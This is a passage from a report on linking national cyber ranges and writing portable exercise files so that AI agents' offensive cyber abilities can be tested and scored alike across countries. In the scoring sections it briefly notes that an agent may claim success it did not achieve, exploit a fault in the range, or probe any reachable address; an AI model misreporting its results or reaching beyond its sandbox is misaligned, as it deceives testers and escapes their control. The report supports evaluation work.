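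The main user is Cyber Coalition, an exercise that NATO has held every year since 2008 and in Estonia since 2013, according to The Baltic Times' *NATO's Cyber Coalition 2022 exercise kicking off in Tallinn* (2022). NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cyber Coalition* describes a control group that gathers in Tallinn while most participants connect remotely over virtual networks. NCIA (2025), NATO's communications agency, counted more than 1,300 experts who joined remotely in 2025, with teams from 29 allies and several partner countries. Past participants from outside the alliance include Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine. More than 1,800 people took part in 2026, according to УНН's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing the Financial Times.

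CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre, works in a similar way. In its Locked Shields exercise, teams take part from their own countries, with Tallinn as the main site (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*). The centre has also begun to use AI agents in exercises, bringing them into Crossed Swords, its training in offensive operations, in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

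Everyone in Cyber Coalition connects to one host, so in ECSO's terms it is neither a federation nor an integration of ranges. If NATO staged the electricity company this way, all fourteen machines could sit in Tallinn, and a Portuguese defender would reach them through a secure connection. The organisers would not need to translate a scenario between two makes of range or coordinate two orchestration systems. They would still have to arrange access for dozens of countries, which NATO has done for over a decade.

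CR14's security clearance is another advantage. Fiorenza writes in *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025* that it is the only cyber centre with NATO accreditation, which goes up to NATO Secret. This is consistent with the Commission's complaint that the EU lacks a cross-border range for classified exercises, because EU and NATO classified information come under separate rules, and CR14 is a single site rather than a service that several national ranges can offer.

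Using a single host for AI assessments would let British, French and Estonian testers run their agents against the same machines after the same reset, removing the most obvious reason for their results to differ. If one group ran an agent several times, the testers would also get some evidence of repeatability, but they would not learn whether another range gives the same score.

Cyber Coalition hasn't had to solve the scoring problem either. NATO Allied Command Transformation stresses that the exercise's participants work together towards a goal and don't compete. The exercise's long history is good evidence that allies can share access to a range, but because it tests cooperation and reporting, it only weakly supports the idea that they could produce comparable measurements there.

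### The US-Australian arrangement

The United States and Australia agreed to develop a virtual cyber training range together as well as share it. On 3 November 2020 they signed a cyber training arrangement worth 215.19 million US dollars over six years. U.S. Cyber Command's *US and Australia sign first-ever cyber agreement to develop virtual training range* (2020) calls it the first cyber-only arrangement between the US Army and an allied nation.

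An arrangement between the United States and Australia covers the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE), a platform on which American cyber forces practise. The US Army leads the platform's development and delivered the first production version in February 2020. The arrangement lets Cyber Command build Australian feedback into the platform. U.S. Cyber Command's *CTC PA signed with Australia* states that the objective is to develop training content and procedures together on PCTE.

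Cyber Command said that before PCTE, American and allied forces spent months building a range for one scenario and then used it once. On PCTE they could keep a scenario, change it and run it again, and the platform could host many separate training activities at the same time. If an American team had built the electricity company on PCTE, Australians could add a new attack to it instead of starting from a list of fourteen machines. Both teams would be using the same software, so no one would have to write a converter first.

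European governments have mostly done the opposite. Each country keeps its own range, and a project tries to make the ranges work together. This protects national control and past investment, and it prevents any one supplier or ally from gaining power over the others. However, every common function needs an agreement and then an adapter for each range. The American and Australian forces avoid much of that work, but Australia depends on a platform whose development the US Army leads. A government that wanted to check an American assessment of an American AI model might not regard an American platform as fully independent.

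Cyber Command's account is an announcement of its own programme and gives no figures on how much content the partners later reused. But the arrangement started from a product already in use, whereas the EDA project started from requirements. It also had two partners instead of eleven, which probably made decisions easier.

### Working links, prototypes and plans

Two efforts were separate from the EDA and PESCO projects. Slovenia and Croatia connected two ranges of the same make for their 2025 exercise, and the EU-funded ECHO project developed a federated range as a research prototype.

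| Effort | What partners share or plan to share | State at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Coalition at CR14 | Remote access to one range | Working; yearly exercise |
| US-Australian arrangement | One training platform and its content | Platform in use when the partners signed in 2020 |
| Slovenian-Croatian link | Two connected ranges | Worked for a two-day exercise in 2025 |
| ECHO | A federated range | Research prototype |
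| EDA project | Connected national ranges, an exercise language and scoring | One live demonstration in 2019; language and scoring unfinished in 2021 |
| PESCO project | A permanent federation | Community and funding support; no permanent federation reported |
| FACT | A federated range for testing equipment | In development from 2024 |
| CITADEL Range | Tools, a common protocol and pooling for existing ranges | In development until 2029 |

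The two arrangements in regular use each rely on one system, so they avoid having to make different ranges behave alike. Governments have also connected separate ranges, but the evidence from this work comes from short events. The evidence for the lasting federation they have promised comes mostly from plans. For AI tests, this record is more encouraging for a government that would accept remote access to a single trusted site than for one that hoped to use a finished European federation.

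CITADEL Range should eventually supply stronger evidence. The Commission requires the consortium to try at least one prototype in both a new live-fire demonstration and an existing one, each with three or more countries. Those trials could show that the tools work across borders. But the call does not require anyone to run the same scenario on two ranges and compare the scores, the trial that AI testers would most need.

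## How are ranges in different countries connected?

If the electricity company's office runs on a range in one country and its control room on a range in another, an attacker has to be able to move from the office to the operator's workstation, and defenders have to be able to see what happens in both halves. Neither group should be able to reach anything else on either range.

For *Federation of Cyber Ranges* (2017), Vallaots connected a small part of the Estonian military range to KYPO, a Czech university range, and measured how well the link worked. He was deputy chief of the Estonian range at the time. He used only two servers in Estonia and one in the Czech Republic, all running the same virtualisation software, but few other projects have published any measurements.

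### The tunnel

A private cable between the two sites would perform best. *The Current State of The Art and Future of European Cyber Range* rejects that option for commercial ranges because of its cost and the trouble of managing it. The paper came from the Cyber Range Focus Group, which coordinated work on ranges across four cybersecurity pilot projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The group compared three cheaper options:

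- A layer 2 link makes both sites behave like one local network, as if someone had plugged the office and the control room into the same switch. It needs a very reliable line and a contract with an internet provider, and operators can't easily rearrange it for each new scenario.
- A software-defined wide area network manages connections among many sites. Each site needs a dedicated appliance, and one body has to deal with the internet providers. According to the group, EDA took this route for its own federation.
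- A layer 3 virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted tunnel across the ordinary internet. It carries traffic between two networks that remain separate.

Vallaots and the developers of ECHO, one of the four pilots, both chose a layer 3 tunnel. This suits the electricity company because traffic between its office and control room has to pass through a firewall anyway. Splitting the office across the tunnel would work less well, because some attacks only succeed between machines on the same local network and could not cross it.

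Encryption can slow a link, but it is hard to predict by how much. *Benchmarking tunnel and encryption methodologies in cloud environments* (2022) reports tests between data centres in which a single stream of data moved at about 87 megabits per second without a tunnel. The speed fell to about 40 through IPsec, a long-established encryption method, and rose to about 150 through WireGuard, a newer one. Encryption doesn't normally make a connection faster, so the WireGuard result probably has more to do with how that network treated a single stream than with WireGuard itself. WireGuard also did not keep this advantage when several streams ran at once. Range operators would do better to test their own route than to choose a tunnel from published speeds.

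### Addresses, routes and names

Vallaots wanted a central authority to assign addresses so that the ranges' addresses wouldn't overlap. The second number in each address would identify the country, and the third a section of its network. An address beginning 10.1 might belong to Estonia and one beginning 10.2 to the Czech Republic. His test was simpler because the two sites already used different blocks. The Estonian router sent anything addressed to the Czech block into the tunnel. The Czech side needs a matching route so that replies can get back.

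If both sites want to keep their addresses, a router can rewrite them as traffic crosses the border, a method called network address translation. ECHO's developers included it in their design. The operator's workstation then appears under one address in the Czech records and another in the Estonian ones, so anyone reconstructing an attack needs the translation rules. Vallaots advised against translation for IPsec tunnels because it can make the connection unreliable.

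Programs also find other machines by name. When an office computer looks up the control room's workstation, a name server has to return an address that works from the office's side of the tunnel. In ECHO's design, the range that connected to a partner's machines managed its own name service and address translation. The partner did not have to change its settings, but the work had to be repeated for each new combination of ranges.

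### Delay and bandwidth

The delay between the Estonian and Czech sites averaged about 46 milliseconds, and the link carried about 1.1 megabytes per second. The Estonian range had internet lines at least a hundred times faster, so the bottleneck was probably elsewhere on the route.

The delay caused little trouble. Vallaots added more artificially and found that a remote desktop, which shows the screen of a distant computer, was pleasant to use below 125 milliseconds of delay and unusable above 400. Bandwidth was more limiting. Browsing a news site through a remote desktop took about 500 kilobytes per second, so the link could support only two people doing it at once. A text-only session needed about 5 kilobytes per second, so the link could have carried more than 200. An AI agent that works by typing commands would therefore use much less of such a link's bandwidth than a team of human defenders,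 unless it copied large files.

Moving whole machines was slow. A Linux machine with a 16-gigabyte disk took about an hour, and a Windows machine with 24 gigabytes took about 100 minutes. At that rate, sending the company's ten office computers one after another would take nearly 17 hours. Creating a new machine remotely was much easier, and took no longer than it would have locally once the installation file was on the Czech server. The management software kept working, though slowly, on a link too poor for almost anything else. So it makes sense for each site to build its own half of the company and to use the tunnel only for instructions and the attack itself.

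Vallaots tested the backup link by switching off the main connection. When the connection was idle, the backup took over with the loss of about two test packets. When he switched it off during a file transfer or while moving a machine, the operation failed every time. He concluded that a standby router alone did not make the link fault-tolerant. A short outage that trainees would barely notice could therefore ruin a long automated attack if the attacker's software could not reconnect.

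### Accounts, clocks and logs

People working across both ranges need accounts on both. A shared login is convenient but creates a common point of failure. Vallaots found that in the VMware software he used, if the login service failed at one site, the other didn't automatically take over. Administrators also had to copy changes between sites by hand. Separate management systems would keep a failure at one site from affecting the other, but Vallaots thought a central system would suit a federation better. One nation would run it, and the others would connect their own servers to it. He wanted permissions narrow enough that participants could restart or reset their own machines but do little else. Nicodème (2020), in *Federated Cyber Range challenges*, planned a link between a Brussels university and the Belgian military academy. He listed central and distributed accounts as alternatives but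 left identity management, logging and monitoring to future work.

The clocks on linked systems must also agree. If the control room's clock is three seconds slow and an intruder opens the breakers two seconds after leaving the office network, the combined records will show the breakers opening before the intruder left. The usual remedy is the Network Time Protocol, in which a machine requests the time from a reference server and estimates how long the reply took to arrive. The estimate assumes that the request and the reply took equally long, so a single exchange can be wrong by at most half the round trip. If the 46 milliseconds between Estonia and the Czech Republic was a round trip, the error would be at most 23 milliseconds. That is accurate enough to put a person's actions in order, but not always to match individual packets.

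A closed range can't connect to a public time server, so the operators have to provide one that both sites can reach. Restoring a machine from a saved copy can also bring back its old clock setting. The machine then has to correct its clock before the next run starts, or the first few minutes of records may be misleading.

Those records can be large. At 1.1 megabytes per second, sending a one-gigabyte recording of network traffic would take up the whole Estonian-Czech link for about 15 minutes. Vallaots recommended a separate management network, with monitoring traffic at low priority so that it wouldn't crowd out important traffic. ECHO's software gathered measurements from each range in batches. For the electricity company, each site could send alarms and scores during the exercise and its full recordings afterwards.

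### Keeping the link within bounds

The tunnel crosses the internet, but machines in the scenario shouldn't be able to send anything outside it. Vallaots expected each range to run its own firewall and intrusion prevention system to keep out malicious traffic from the internet. Operators can also set a firewall to block outgoing traffic. They have to protect other users of the same range too. While the Estonians attack the control room, the Czech range might be hosting a university class or another ministry's exercise.

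Routers can enforce this separation with access lists, which are sets of rules that the router checks in order until one matches. The order is easy to get wrong. If a rule that admits all Estonian traffic comes before one that protects the university class, the router admits that traffic without checking the second rule.

ECHO's developers reduced the danger by ending each tunnel inside a scenario. They had considered permanent tunnels between the ranges' whole infrastructures, but the focus group judged the routing and security work overwhelming. The host range's outer firewall instead forwards each incoming connection to the right scenario, so an Estonian attacker arrives inside the electricity company and not on the Czech range's management network. This is a sensible default for tests with AI agents, because an agent may try any address it can reach.

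### ECHO's marketplace

ECHO's developers built the federation as a marketplace so that customers could order an exercise without knowing which ranges could supply it. A port authority, for instance, might need to simulate both ships and a power supply but not know who in Europe could do so. Oikonomou and colleagues also hoped that sales would cover the system's running costs and perhaps make a profit. The focus group added that a marketplace becomes more attractive as more people use it. This makes it hard to start one, since customers have little reason to visit while there are few ranges, and range operators have little reason to join while there are few customers.

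An order for the electricity company would go through these steps:

1. The customer picks a ready-made service or answers a series of questions about what it needs. The software records the answers in ECHO's own description language.
2. A program called the service broker compares the request with a list of what each range can do, how much it can host and when it is free. For a custom order it looks for a single provider, then for an existing group of providers, and then for a possible new group.
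3. The broker drafts a proposal, and a billing component adds the price. The customer and the providers negotiate, and if several providers are involved they choose one to lead.
4. Once they agree, the broker reserves the machines. On the start date the marketplace sends an activation request to each range.
5. The ranges build their parts of the company and connect them through VPN tunnels. The customer then logs in through the providers' own remote access systems, because the marketplace offers no direct access to the exercise.

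Oikonomou and colleagues expected that staff at each range would still have to do some of this work by hand.

The ranges ran on different products, and a component called the gateway had to hide those differences from the rest of the system. *Federating cyber-ranges* describes how Angelini and Tarquini's team at Link Campus University in Italy built the gateway. Each range runs a small program that turns the gateway's requests into commands for that range's product. This program is called an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI. A range can run several of these programs, written in different programming languages.

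Angelini and Tarquini say that a provider can join just by writing such a program to fit a simple interface. This probably understates the work, because even if the interface is simple, somebody still has to make each product create the right machines and networks in response. The gateway also does not make scenarios portable, and the focus group found in 2021 that organisations wanting to share them had to use the same platform.

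The tunnels were easier to standardise. ECHO's developers put the VPN software in a virtual machine that could run on any range, whatever virtualisation product it used. A tunnel needs one such machine at each end. If every range connects directly to every other, N ranges need N(N − 1)/2 tunnels, so three ranges need three tunnels and ten need 45. Nicodème also considers connecting every range to a central site. Ten ranges would then need only nine tunnels if one of them served as the centre, but a failure there would cut off all the others.

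Oikonomou and colleagues tested the design with an exercise in which attackers caused untraceable disruptions at several electricity producers. The exercise combined the ranges of three companies, VisionSpace, RHEA and Guardtime, and needed only four VPN machines, presumably for two tunnels. This is reasonable evidence that the parts worked together, but weaker evidence that outsiders could join easily, because RHEA and Guardtime staff co-wrote the paper. The paper gives no delays or transfer speeds to compare with the Estonian-Czech link.

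Mengidis, Bozhilova and colleagues, in *Leveraging Cyber Ranges for Prototyping, Certification and Training*, set out three further demonstrations: a training course, support for research and development, and the security certification of two new products, one of them a tool for monitoring cyber threats on ships. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, ECHO completed all seven of its planned and added demonstrations, and the federated range reached technology readiness level 8. On the EU's nine-level scale, level 8 means that a system is complete and qualified, and level 9 that it has been proven in operation.

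ECHO's account of its work stops in early 2023, 49 months after the project began. It is unclear whether the marketplace has had a customer since then, and the level 8 rating doesn't show either way. Research on the technique continued. *Automation of cyber range federation using KYPO CRP* (2023), a Belgian thesis, describes work on automatically setting up VPN links between ranges on the KYPO platform.

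FORESIGHT, another Horizon 2020 project, had a similar aim but focused on aviation, shipping and power grids. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* says the project extended commercial ranges and gave users an interconnected environment for exercises spanning these sectors. FORESIGHT's reporting also ended in March 2023.

### How Red Ranger joined

Red Ranger, a range built by a software institute and a cybersecurity laboratory in Sofia, joined ECHO from outside the validation exercise. It was well suited to joining because it already consisted of several small ranges with different jobs. *Towards a Robust and Scalable Cyber Range Federation for Sectoral Cyber/Hybrid Exercising* (Sharkov, Todorova and colleagues, 2022) describes giving each of these small ranges its own VPN server. One handled administration, including the name service and a central account system. Another collected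 security records from all the machines in a searchable database for the defenders.

The joint scenario concerned drinking water. An attacker used Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw, to take over the application that monitored sensor readings, and then found the password to its database. The attacker changed the database to inflate every new reading, which turned the control points on a public map red although the water was fine. Every hour, a hidden program restored the change if the defenders had removed it. To succeed, the defenders had to find both the program and the change, explain the attack and propose a way to repair the data.

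This was a good exercise but a limited test of integration. Sharkov and colleagues say that the scenario was contained in a single range, so the attack may never have crossed between separate ones. ECHO's main visible contribution was its early warning system, which gave the defenders extra alerts and messaging. The same paper says that integrating ECHO's federation procedures into Red Ranger was still planned. The Sofia team had shown that it could connect to ECHO's tools, but not that a customer could order a joint exercise through the marketplace and receive it from both.

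### The Slovenian-Croatian link

Slovenia and Croatia had an easier starting point because both used a range from SimSpace, an American company. *National Guard, Adriatic Partners Strengthen Cyber Defense Skills* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the United States paid for the two ranges and donated them in late 2023. According to GOV.SI, the idea of linking them came up at about the same time. The two countries formally confirmed the project in February 2025 and had completed their two-day exercise by the beginning of July.

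The link may have required no further investment, as the Slovenian ministry claims, but it depended on the donation. Another pair of countries would first have to buy two matching ranges or find someone to donate them.

The ministry concluded from the exercise that the link worked technically. SimSpace's *Continuous Mission Rehearsal for Allied Nations* reports that defenders saw no difference between the range and their real systems, but SimSpace is describing its own product. Neither source gives the delay, the bandwidth or the type of tunnel. SimSpace also calls the environment air-gapped, which normally means that it has no connection to outside networks. The two sites were exchanging traffic, so here the term presumably means that the joined ranges had no connection to the internet or to working government systems.

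Accounts also differ on when the ranges were first connected. Hughes says they were first connected for a June 2026 exercise in Zagreb, but Slovenia had announced a connection a year earlier. More than 100 people from seven European countries and seven US states took part in the Zagreb exercise. The Slovenian announcement is quite specific about a connection in 2025, so 2026 was most likely the first time a larger multinational exercise had used the link. If so, the link worked at least twice, which is better evidence than a single two-day event. However, SimSpace staff helped to run the ranges in 2026, so the exercise's success doesn't show that the two armed forces could manage without the supplier.

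Because Slovenia and Croatia used the same product, they avoided much of the work that ECHO's developers had to do. They did not need a separate translation program for each make of range, and both sites could already run the same kind of scenario. They would still have needed a tunnel, an address plan, accounts and a way to collect records. Their task was also easier because only two governments had to agree and neither needed a marketplace with prices and contracts.

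However, Vallaots's experiment supports giving it a good share. His link worked well between sites with the same virtualisation software, VMware. He then tried to manage both VMware and a different product, KVM, through a single open-source tool. On KVM, the tool could restart machines and change their settings, but it could not reliably turn them on and off or move them. Even with VMware, it failed to show saved machine states that administrators had created outside the tool. Anyone who has to return a network to the same starting point before every run needs these basic operations.

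The Slovenian-Croatian model is likely to spread through further purchases or donations of the same product. Slovenia wants to extend the link to other countries in the region, and Hughes reports that several participants in the 2026 exercise have received similar ranges or expect to. SimSpace says Slovenia's range has hosted ten exercises with 350 participants since February 2024, including a week-long national exercise in September 2025. A neighbour with a SimSpace range could probably join without much difficulty, but one that had already invested in another product would need a second range or an adapter like the one ECHO's developers built.

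## Can an exercise be written once and scored alike on different ranges?

Slovenia and Croatia own the same make of range, so a scenario written for one country's range should also run on the other's. Governments with different makes of range need a file that each range's software can turn into the same exercise. Researchers have designed many notations, called scenario description languages, for writing such files.

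### What a scenario file has to state

Costa, Russo and Armando (2020) proposed the Virtual Scenario Description Language (VSDL) in *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL*. An exercise author states only what matters about a network and leaves the rest to software. The author can specify networks and firewall rules, hardware, software, files, users and their permissions, and changes over time. For the electricity company, that might mean a Windows computer for the clerk, a file on it containing the administrator's password, and a firewall with one route into the control room. The author can leave out the size of the clerk's disk, which probably doesn't matter.

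VSDL's software turns each statement into a mathematical condition. It then adds conditions for the limits of the range, such as how much disk space it has left, and for rules that every network must obey, such as that two machines on one network can't share an address. A program called a solver then searches for values that meet all the conditions.

Suppose the author wants at least 40 gigabytes of disk on each of the ten office computers, but the range has only 300 gigabytes free. The computers need at least 400 gigabytes in total, so the solver reports that no solution exists. The author can then repeat the check without the range's limits. If the solver now finds a solution, the scenario is consistent and the range is too small.

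Once there is a solution, a translator converts it into instructions for a particular platform. *Formalizing Attack Scenario Description* (2025) explains this kind of step with three levels of abstraction borrowed from software engineering. The most abstract level might contain only "the attacker steals the administrator's password". The middle level adds detail that would hold on any platform, such as reading the password from a file on a Windows computer. The lowest level has the exact commands and addresses for one range. VSDL's translator produces scripts for two existing tools. Packer prepares the disk images, and Terraform creates the machines and networks on OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. A scheduler runs further scripts whenever the network has to change during the exercise.

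Software that fills gaps in a scenario may do so in ways the author didn't expect. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a phone has to leave a laboratory network before minute 40. They describe it as leaving after 40 minutes, but solvers tend to pick the smallest values they can, and in the sample solution the phone leaves after one minute. A solver could even choose zero, and the phone would never join the network. Costa and colleagues reasonably attribute this to an underspecified scenario, but they also say that users can swap in a different solver, which might choose minute 39 from the same file.

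VSDL describes the network better than the events on it. In 2020 its designers still intended to add background traffic and sets of planned attack steps. Skandylas and Asplund (2026), in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, define a scenario more broadly, as an environment, a set of roles with people or software to play them, and a storyline with goals and permitted actions. Their software generates all three and can run the result in a simplified simulation or on virtual machines. They intended developers to train automated attackers or defenders in the simulation, with fewer resources, and then evaluate them on the more realistic virtual machines. This is some evidence that one description can serve two kinds of environment, although the same team wrote both environments and did not intend them to be equally realistic.

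### Many languages and no common one

*A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* covers 107 publications from 2010 to 2025 and sorts scenario description languages into two families. Many ranges use a general-purpose text format, such as YAML or JSON, with their own list of permitted fields. These files are easy to read, but they usually describe the machines and leave out the story, goals and scoring. Specialised languages such as VSDL can express more and allow deeper checks, but they are harder to learn and fewer people use them. One of them, CRACK, extends TOSCA, an industry standard for describing cloud applications. CRACK's software checks that the planned attack paths and objectives are consistent before deployment.

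Only two of the languages in the survey, presumably VSDL and CRACK, had formal semantics, which are rules that define exactly what each statement means. Without such rules, two programmers could follow the same manual and write translators that build different networks from the same description.

The survey found that each platform tends to have its own format, so CRACK can't directly import a scenario written for the Czech platform KYPO. ECHO and other projects have proposed common languages, but none has become a widely adopted standard.

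The survey also found that most languages name an attacker's technique without giving the commands to carry it out. An author might specify that the attacker gains administrator rights, but not the flaw or tool used. An instructor can fill in such details before a class. In a test of AI intrusion, the attack may take anywhere from five commands to five hundred, depending on these details.

### ACTING and its language

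The EDF-supported ACTING platform combines a scenario language with a shared scoring system. According to cylab.be's *Advanced European platform and network of Cybersecurity training and exercises centres*, ACTING has 28 partners from 13 EU countries and the support of six defence ministries. The partners began in December 2022, building on ECHO's federation, and are due to finish in December 2026. The European Defence Agency (2021) had already started work on an exercise language for its own project.

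ACTING is a layer of software over ranges that other organisations own. Christou and colleagues say it is not itself a range, and they acknowledge that its value depends on those organisations offering services through it. Customers can order courses, tabletop exercises and range scenarios. To design a scenario, they drag machines, networks, traffic generators and scoring modules onto a canvas.

As in ECHO's marketplace, a broker matches the customer's design with suitable ranges. It checks the Capacity-Capability Map, a record of what each range offers and what others have reserved. Suppose one range has 200 free virtual machines but no breaker controllers, while another has controllers but room for only ten machines. Neither could host the fourteen-machine electricity company alone, so the broker might propose using both. If the broker finds nothing suitable, it offers a ranked list of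 alternatives. If it finds a match, it reserves the machines once ACTING has produced an invoice, and passes the order to the operators.

Operators enter and update the map's information themselves, so it has the same limits as ECSO's checklist.

ACTING's language is called the Exercise Description Language – First Generation (EDL-FG). Its files are in YAML, which uses indentation to show structure. They describe the computers, networks and other equipment, and what Christou and colleagues call the screenplay. The screenplay consists of storylines, events, the actions expected of participants, and injects, which are things the organisers introduce during the exercise, such as a malicious email. A trigger starts an event at a set time or when a condition is met.

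EDL-FG's designers reused existing catalogues and standards where they could:

- MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, supplies labels for the steps of an attack.
- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) supplies labels for types of flaw, such as storing a password in plain text.
- TOSCA supplies ways to describe how machines and services depend on each other.
- NIST's NICE framework supplies the roles and skills that an exercise is meant to train.

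One malicious email can therefore carry an ATT&CK label for the technique, a CWE label for the type of flaw it exploits, and a NICE role for the person who should respond. This is a sensible way to help trainers and engineers from different countries understand each other, but the CWE label doesn't specify which particular flaw the range has to contain.

Software can check an EDL-FG file against a schema, which lists the fields the file may contain and the type of value each one takes. This catches a missing field or a word where a number should be. VSDL's solver goes further and looks for a network that meets all the author's conditions, but finding one doesn't prove that anyone can carry out the attack.

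Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026) show in *ScenarioForge* that a file can load without producing a usable network. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write 50 network definitions directly, without an example to follow. Thirty-five loaded but contained no machines, and only four produced a working network layout. With a full set of examples and permitted terms, the model produced 41 working layouts.

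### One file on two ranges

The following invented fragment describes part of the electricity company. It resembles EDL-FG in structure but doesn't follow its exact syntax.

```yaml
assets:
  - id: clerk-pc
    type: compute
    os: Windows 11
    network: office
    weakness: CWE-256      # password in plain text
  - id: breaker-controller
    type: custom
    network: control-room
events:
  - id: malicious-email
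    trigger: 10 minutes after start
    inject: send email to clerk-pc
    technique: T1566.001   # email attachment
metrics:
  - id: breakers-opened
    type: task
    source: breaker-controller
    weight: 40
```

Suppose a northern institute has an OpenStack range and a southern one has a VMware range with a real breaker controller. The file passes the schema check at both. Each institute's translator then looks for a Windows 11 image in its own library, creates the two networks and plants the weakness. The results might differ as follows.

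| Line in the file | Northern range | Southern range |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | January image without later updates | September image with all updates |
| CWE-256 | Password in a text file on the clerk's desktop | Password in an old script in a shared folder |
| Malicious email | Simulated clerk opens it at once | Simulated clerk opens it an hour later |
| Breaker controller | Software imitation | Physical device |

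Both institutes have followed the file. But an agent that starts by listing the files on the desktop would find the password almost immediately on the northern range, and might use much of its token budget searching for it on the southern range. This difference hardly matters for a training course, where some variety may even be useful.

The author could add the Windows build number, the location of the password file and the clerk's exact behaviour. EDL-FG's designers expect users to add new fields, so the language should be able to hold these details. But each addition may exclude ranges that can't match it. A file for a common AI test would therefore have to be much stricter than one for a training catalogue, and fewer ranges could run it.

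### How ACTING calculates a score

At each participating range, a local program collects records and matches actions to trainees. A central program combines the data from all the ranges and produces the reports. For each exercise, the central program receives a configuration file with the metrics, the reference answers and the locations of the data. In an example from Christou and colleagues, the data come from a log of commands typed into a terminal.

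The system supports four types of metric for range scenarios:

- Time metrics measure how long something takes, such as switching on a firewall.
- Quantity metrics count correct actions, such as the number of commands executed.
- Sequence metrics compare the trainee's commands, and their order, with a reference solution. The comparison is approximate, so small differences don't make it fail.
- Task metrics record whether the trainee achieved something, such as blocking a particular port.

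The system first combines metrics into a score for each unit, meaning one part of the exercise, and then combines the units into a final score. Christou and colleagues show weights for both stages but don't print the formula. The simplest reading is a weighted average:

unit score = sum of (metric weight × metric score) ÷ sum of metric weights − hint deductions

final score = sum of (unit weight × unit score) ÷ sum of unit weights

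Suppose a trainee plays the attacker against the electricity company, and each metric is scored from 0 to 100. The trainee scores 50 for the time taken to reach the login server, 75 for the number of commands, 60 for their sequence and 100 for opening the breakers. The first three metrics have a weight of 20 each and the last has 40. The unit score before hints is (20 × 50 + 20 × 75 + 20 × 60 + 40 × 100) ÷ 100, or 77.

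The trainee asked for one hint. Deducting 10 points for it, as in Christou and colleagues' sample file, leaves 67. If this unit is weighted 80 and a quiz score of 90 is weighted 20, the final score is 0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 90 = 71.6.

The two-level design suits a federation because each range can keep its own logging system, as long as its local program delivers data in the agreed form, and the central program applies the same arithmetic to all of them. But the scores are comparable only if the local programs measure the same things. An agent's scaffold might send commands to a machine without using the terminal that ACTING's local program monitors, and the range would then record fewer commands than the agent had issued.

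### Which scores suit an AI agent

Task completion is the best fit, provided that the range verifies it. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can open the breakers should read the breakers' state, because the agent may report success when it has failed. Acosta and colleagues' ScenarioForge software works this way, checking objectives against the running machines rather than the written plan. It also tests that permitted connections work and forbidden ones fail. On the electricity company's network, this would reveal a misconfigured firewall that let the whole office network reach the control room. Testers would still need the logs, since an agent might open the breakers through a fault in the range itself.

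Sequence metrics suit AI agents badly. An instructor may have good reasons to teach one procedure, but an intruder who finds another way in is no less dangerous. The same weights as before can even rank two agents the wrong way round:

| Metric | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the login server | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Number of commands | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Match with the reference sequence | 20 | 10 | 100 |
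| Breakers opened | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Unit score | | 56 | 60 |

Agent A works slowly and takes an unusual route but cuts the power. Agent B copies the first part of the reference solution perfectly and then gets stuck, yet scores higher.

Hint deductions cause a similar problem. Deducting 10 points for a hint is arbitrary, and the resulting score doesn't show whether the agent could have continued without the hint. Testers would learn more by giving no hints, or by giving every agent the same ones and reporting those runs separately.

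The other two types can be useful if testers define them carefully. Elapsed time shows how long defenders would have to react, but it also depends on how quickly the model's provider returns each answer. The number of machines an agent takes over is meaningful, but the number of commands is less so, because one agent might put into a single script what another enters as twenty commands.

ACTING can also score written answers. Similarity to a reference answer counts for 80 per cent of the mark, spelling for 10 per cent and clarity for 10 per cent. A language model would probably get most of the marks for spelling and clarity even with no information about the network.

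Testers could avoid most of these problems by using only task metrics and setting the hint deduction to zero. They would also have to agree not to change the metrics, because ACTING lets whoever runs an exercise adjust them before it starts.

An AI test needs information that a training exercise doesn't, such as the model, its scaffold and its token budget. Christou and colleagues mention no fields for these in their account of EDL-FG. Software for AI testing, such as the free Inspect Cyber from Britain's AI Security Institute, is closer to what is needed. In Inspect Cyber, testers write one file for the evaluation and another for the machines it requires. They can then create variants, for instance with different instructions for the agent, and are encouraged to verify that the task has a solution.

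Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, can run on Docker or Kubernetes, two systems for running containers. Some tasks come with a reference solution that testers can run to check that the task works. By default, an agent's attempt ends after three wrong answers or 30 messages, but testers can change both limits, so two institutes would have to agree on them before testing.

The file that defines the evaluation should be fairly easy to move between sites, because it is separate from the file that describes the machines. The machine file is harder to move because each system that supplies the machines has its own default configuration files, according to the AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect. An institute with a different kind of range might have to rewrite that file.

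### Does the same file produce the same test?

Christou and colleagues present three scenarios to show that ACTING works. In the first, malware on USB sticks spreads through a military command network and falsifies the positions of equipment. The second, set at sea, combines false satellite navigation signals with ransomware. The third involves the theft of classified information from a military base. The paper includes a network diagram for the first scenario and a trainee's scores from the second.

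They do not report running any of the three on two different ranges and comparing the results. They leave quantitative measurements, baselines and validation to future work, and plan to develop EDL-FG into a mature language. ACTING is therefore good evidence that one file can hold a network, a story and a scoring plan, but the claim that the file is portable still rests mainly on its design.

Earlier work suggests that the same exercise file could produce targets of different difficulty. In VSDL, an author can state that a machine "suffers from" a known vulnerability, and the software looks up which products have it. For one flaw from 2015, the matches included several Oracle products and many versions of a common Linux library, and a range could use any of them. An agent might easily break into one because of a second, unrelated flaw but fail to break into another.

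A translator may also have to make substitutions. Acosta and colleagues had two language models write 50 scenarios each in ScenarioForge, and all 100 produced valid network layouts. When the researchers started the machines, 46 of one model's scenarios and 47 of the other's passed every check the first time. One of the seven that failed had a temporary fault and passed unchanged on a second attempt. The other six passed only after the researchers swapped in containers that had already worked on the same type of processor. Such swaps are reasonable for a class, but in a comparison of AI models they could mean that two sites had given their agents different targets.

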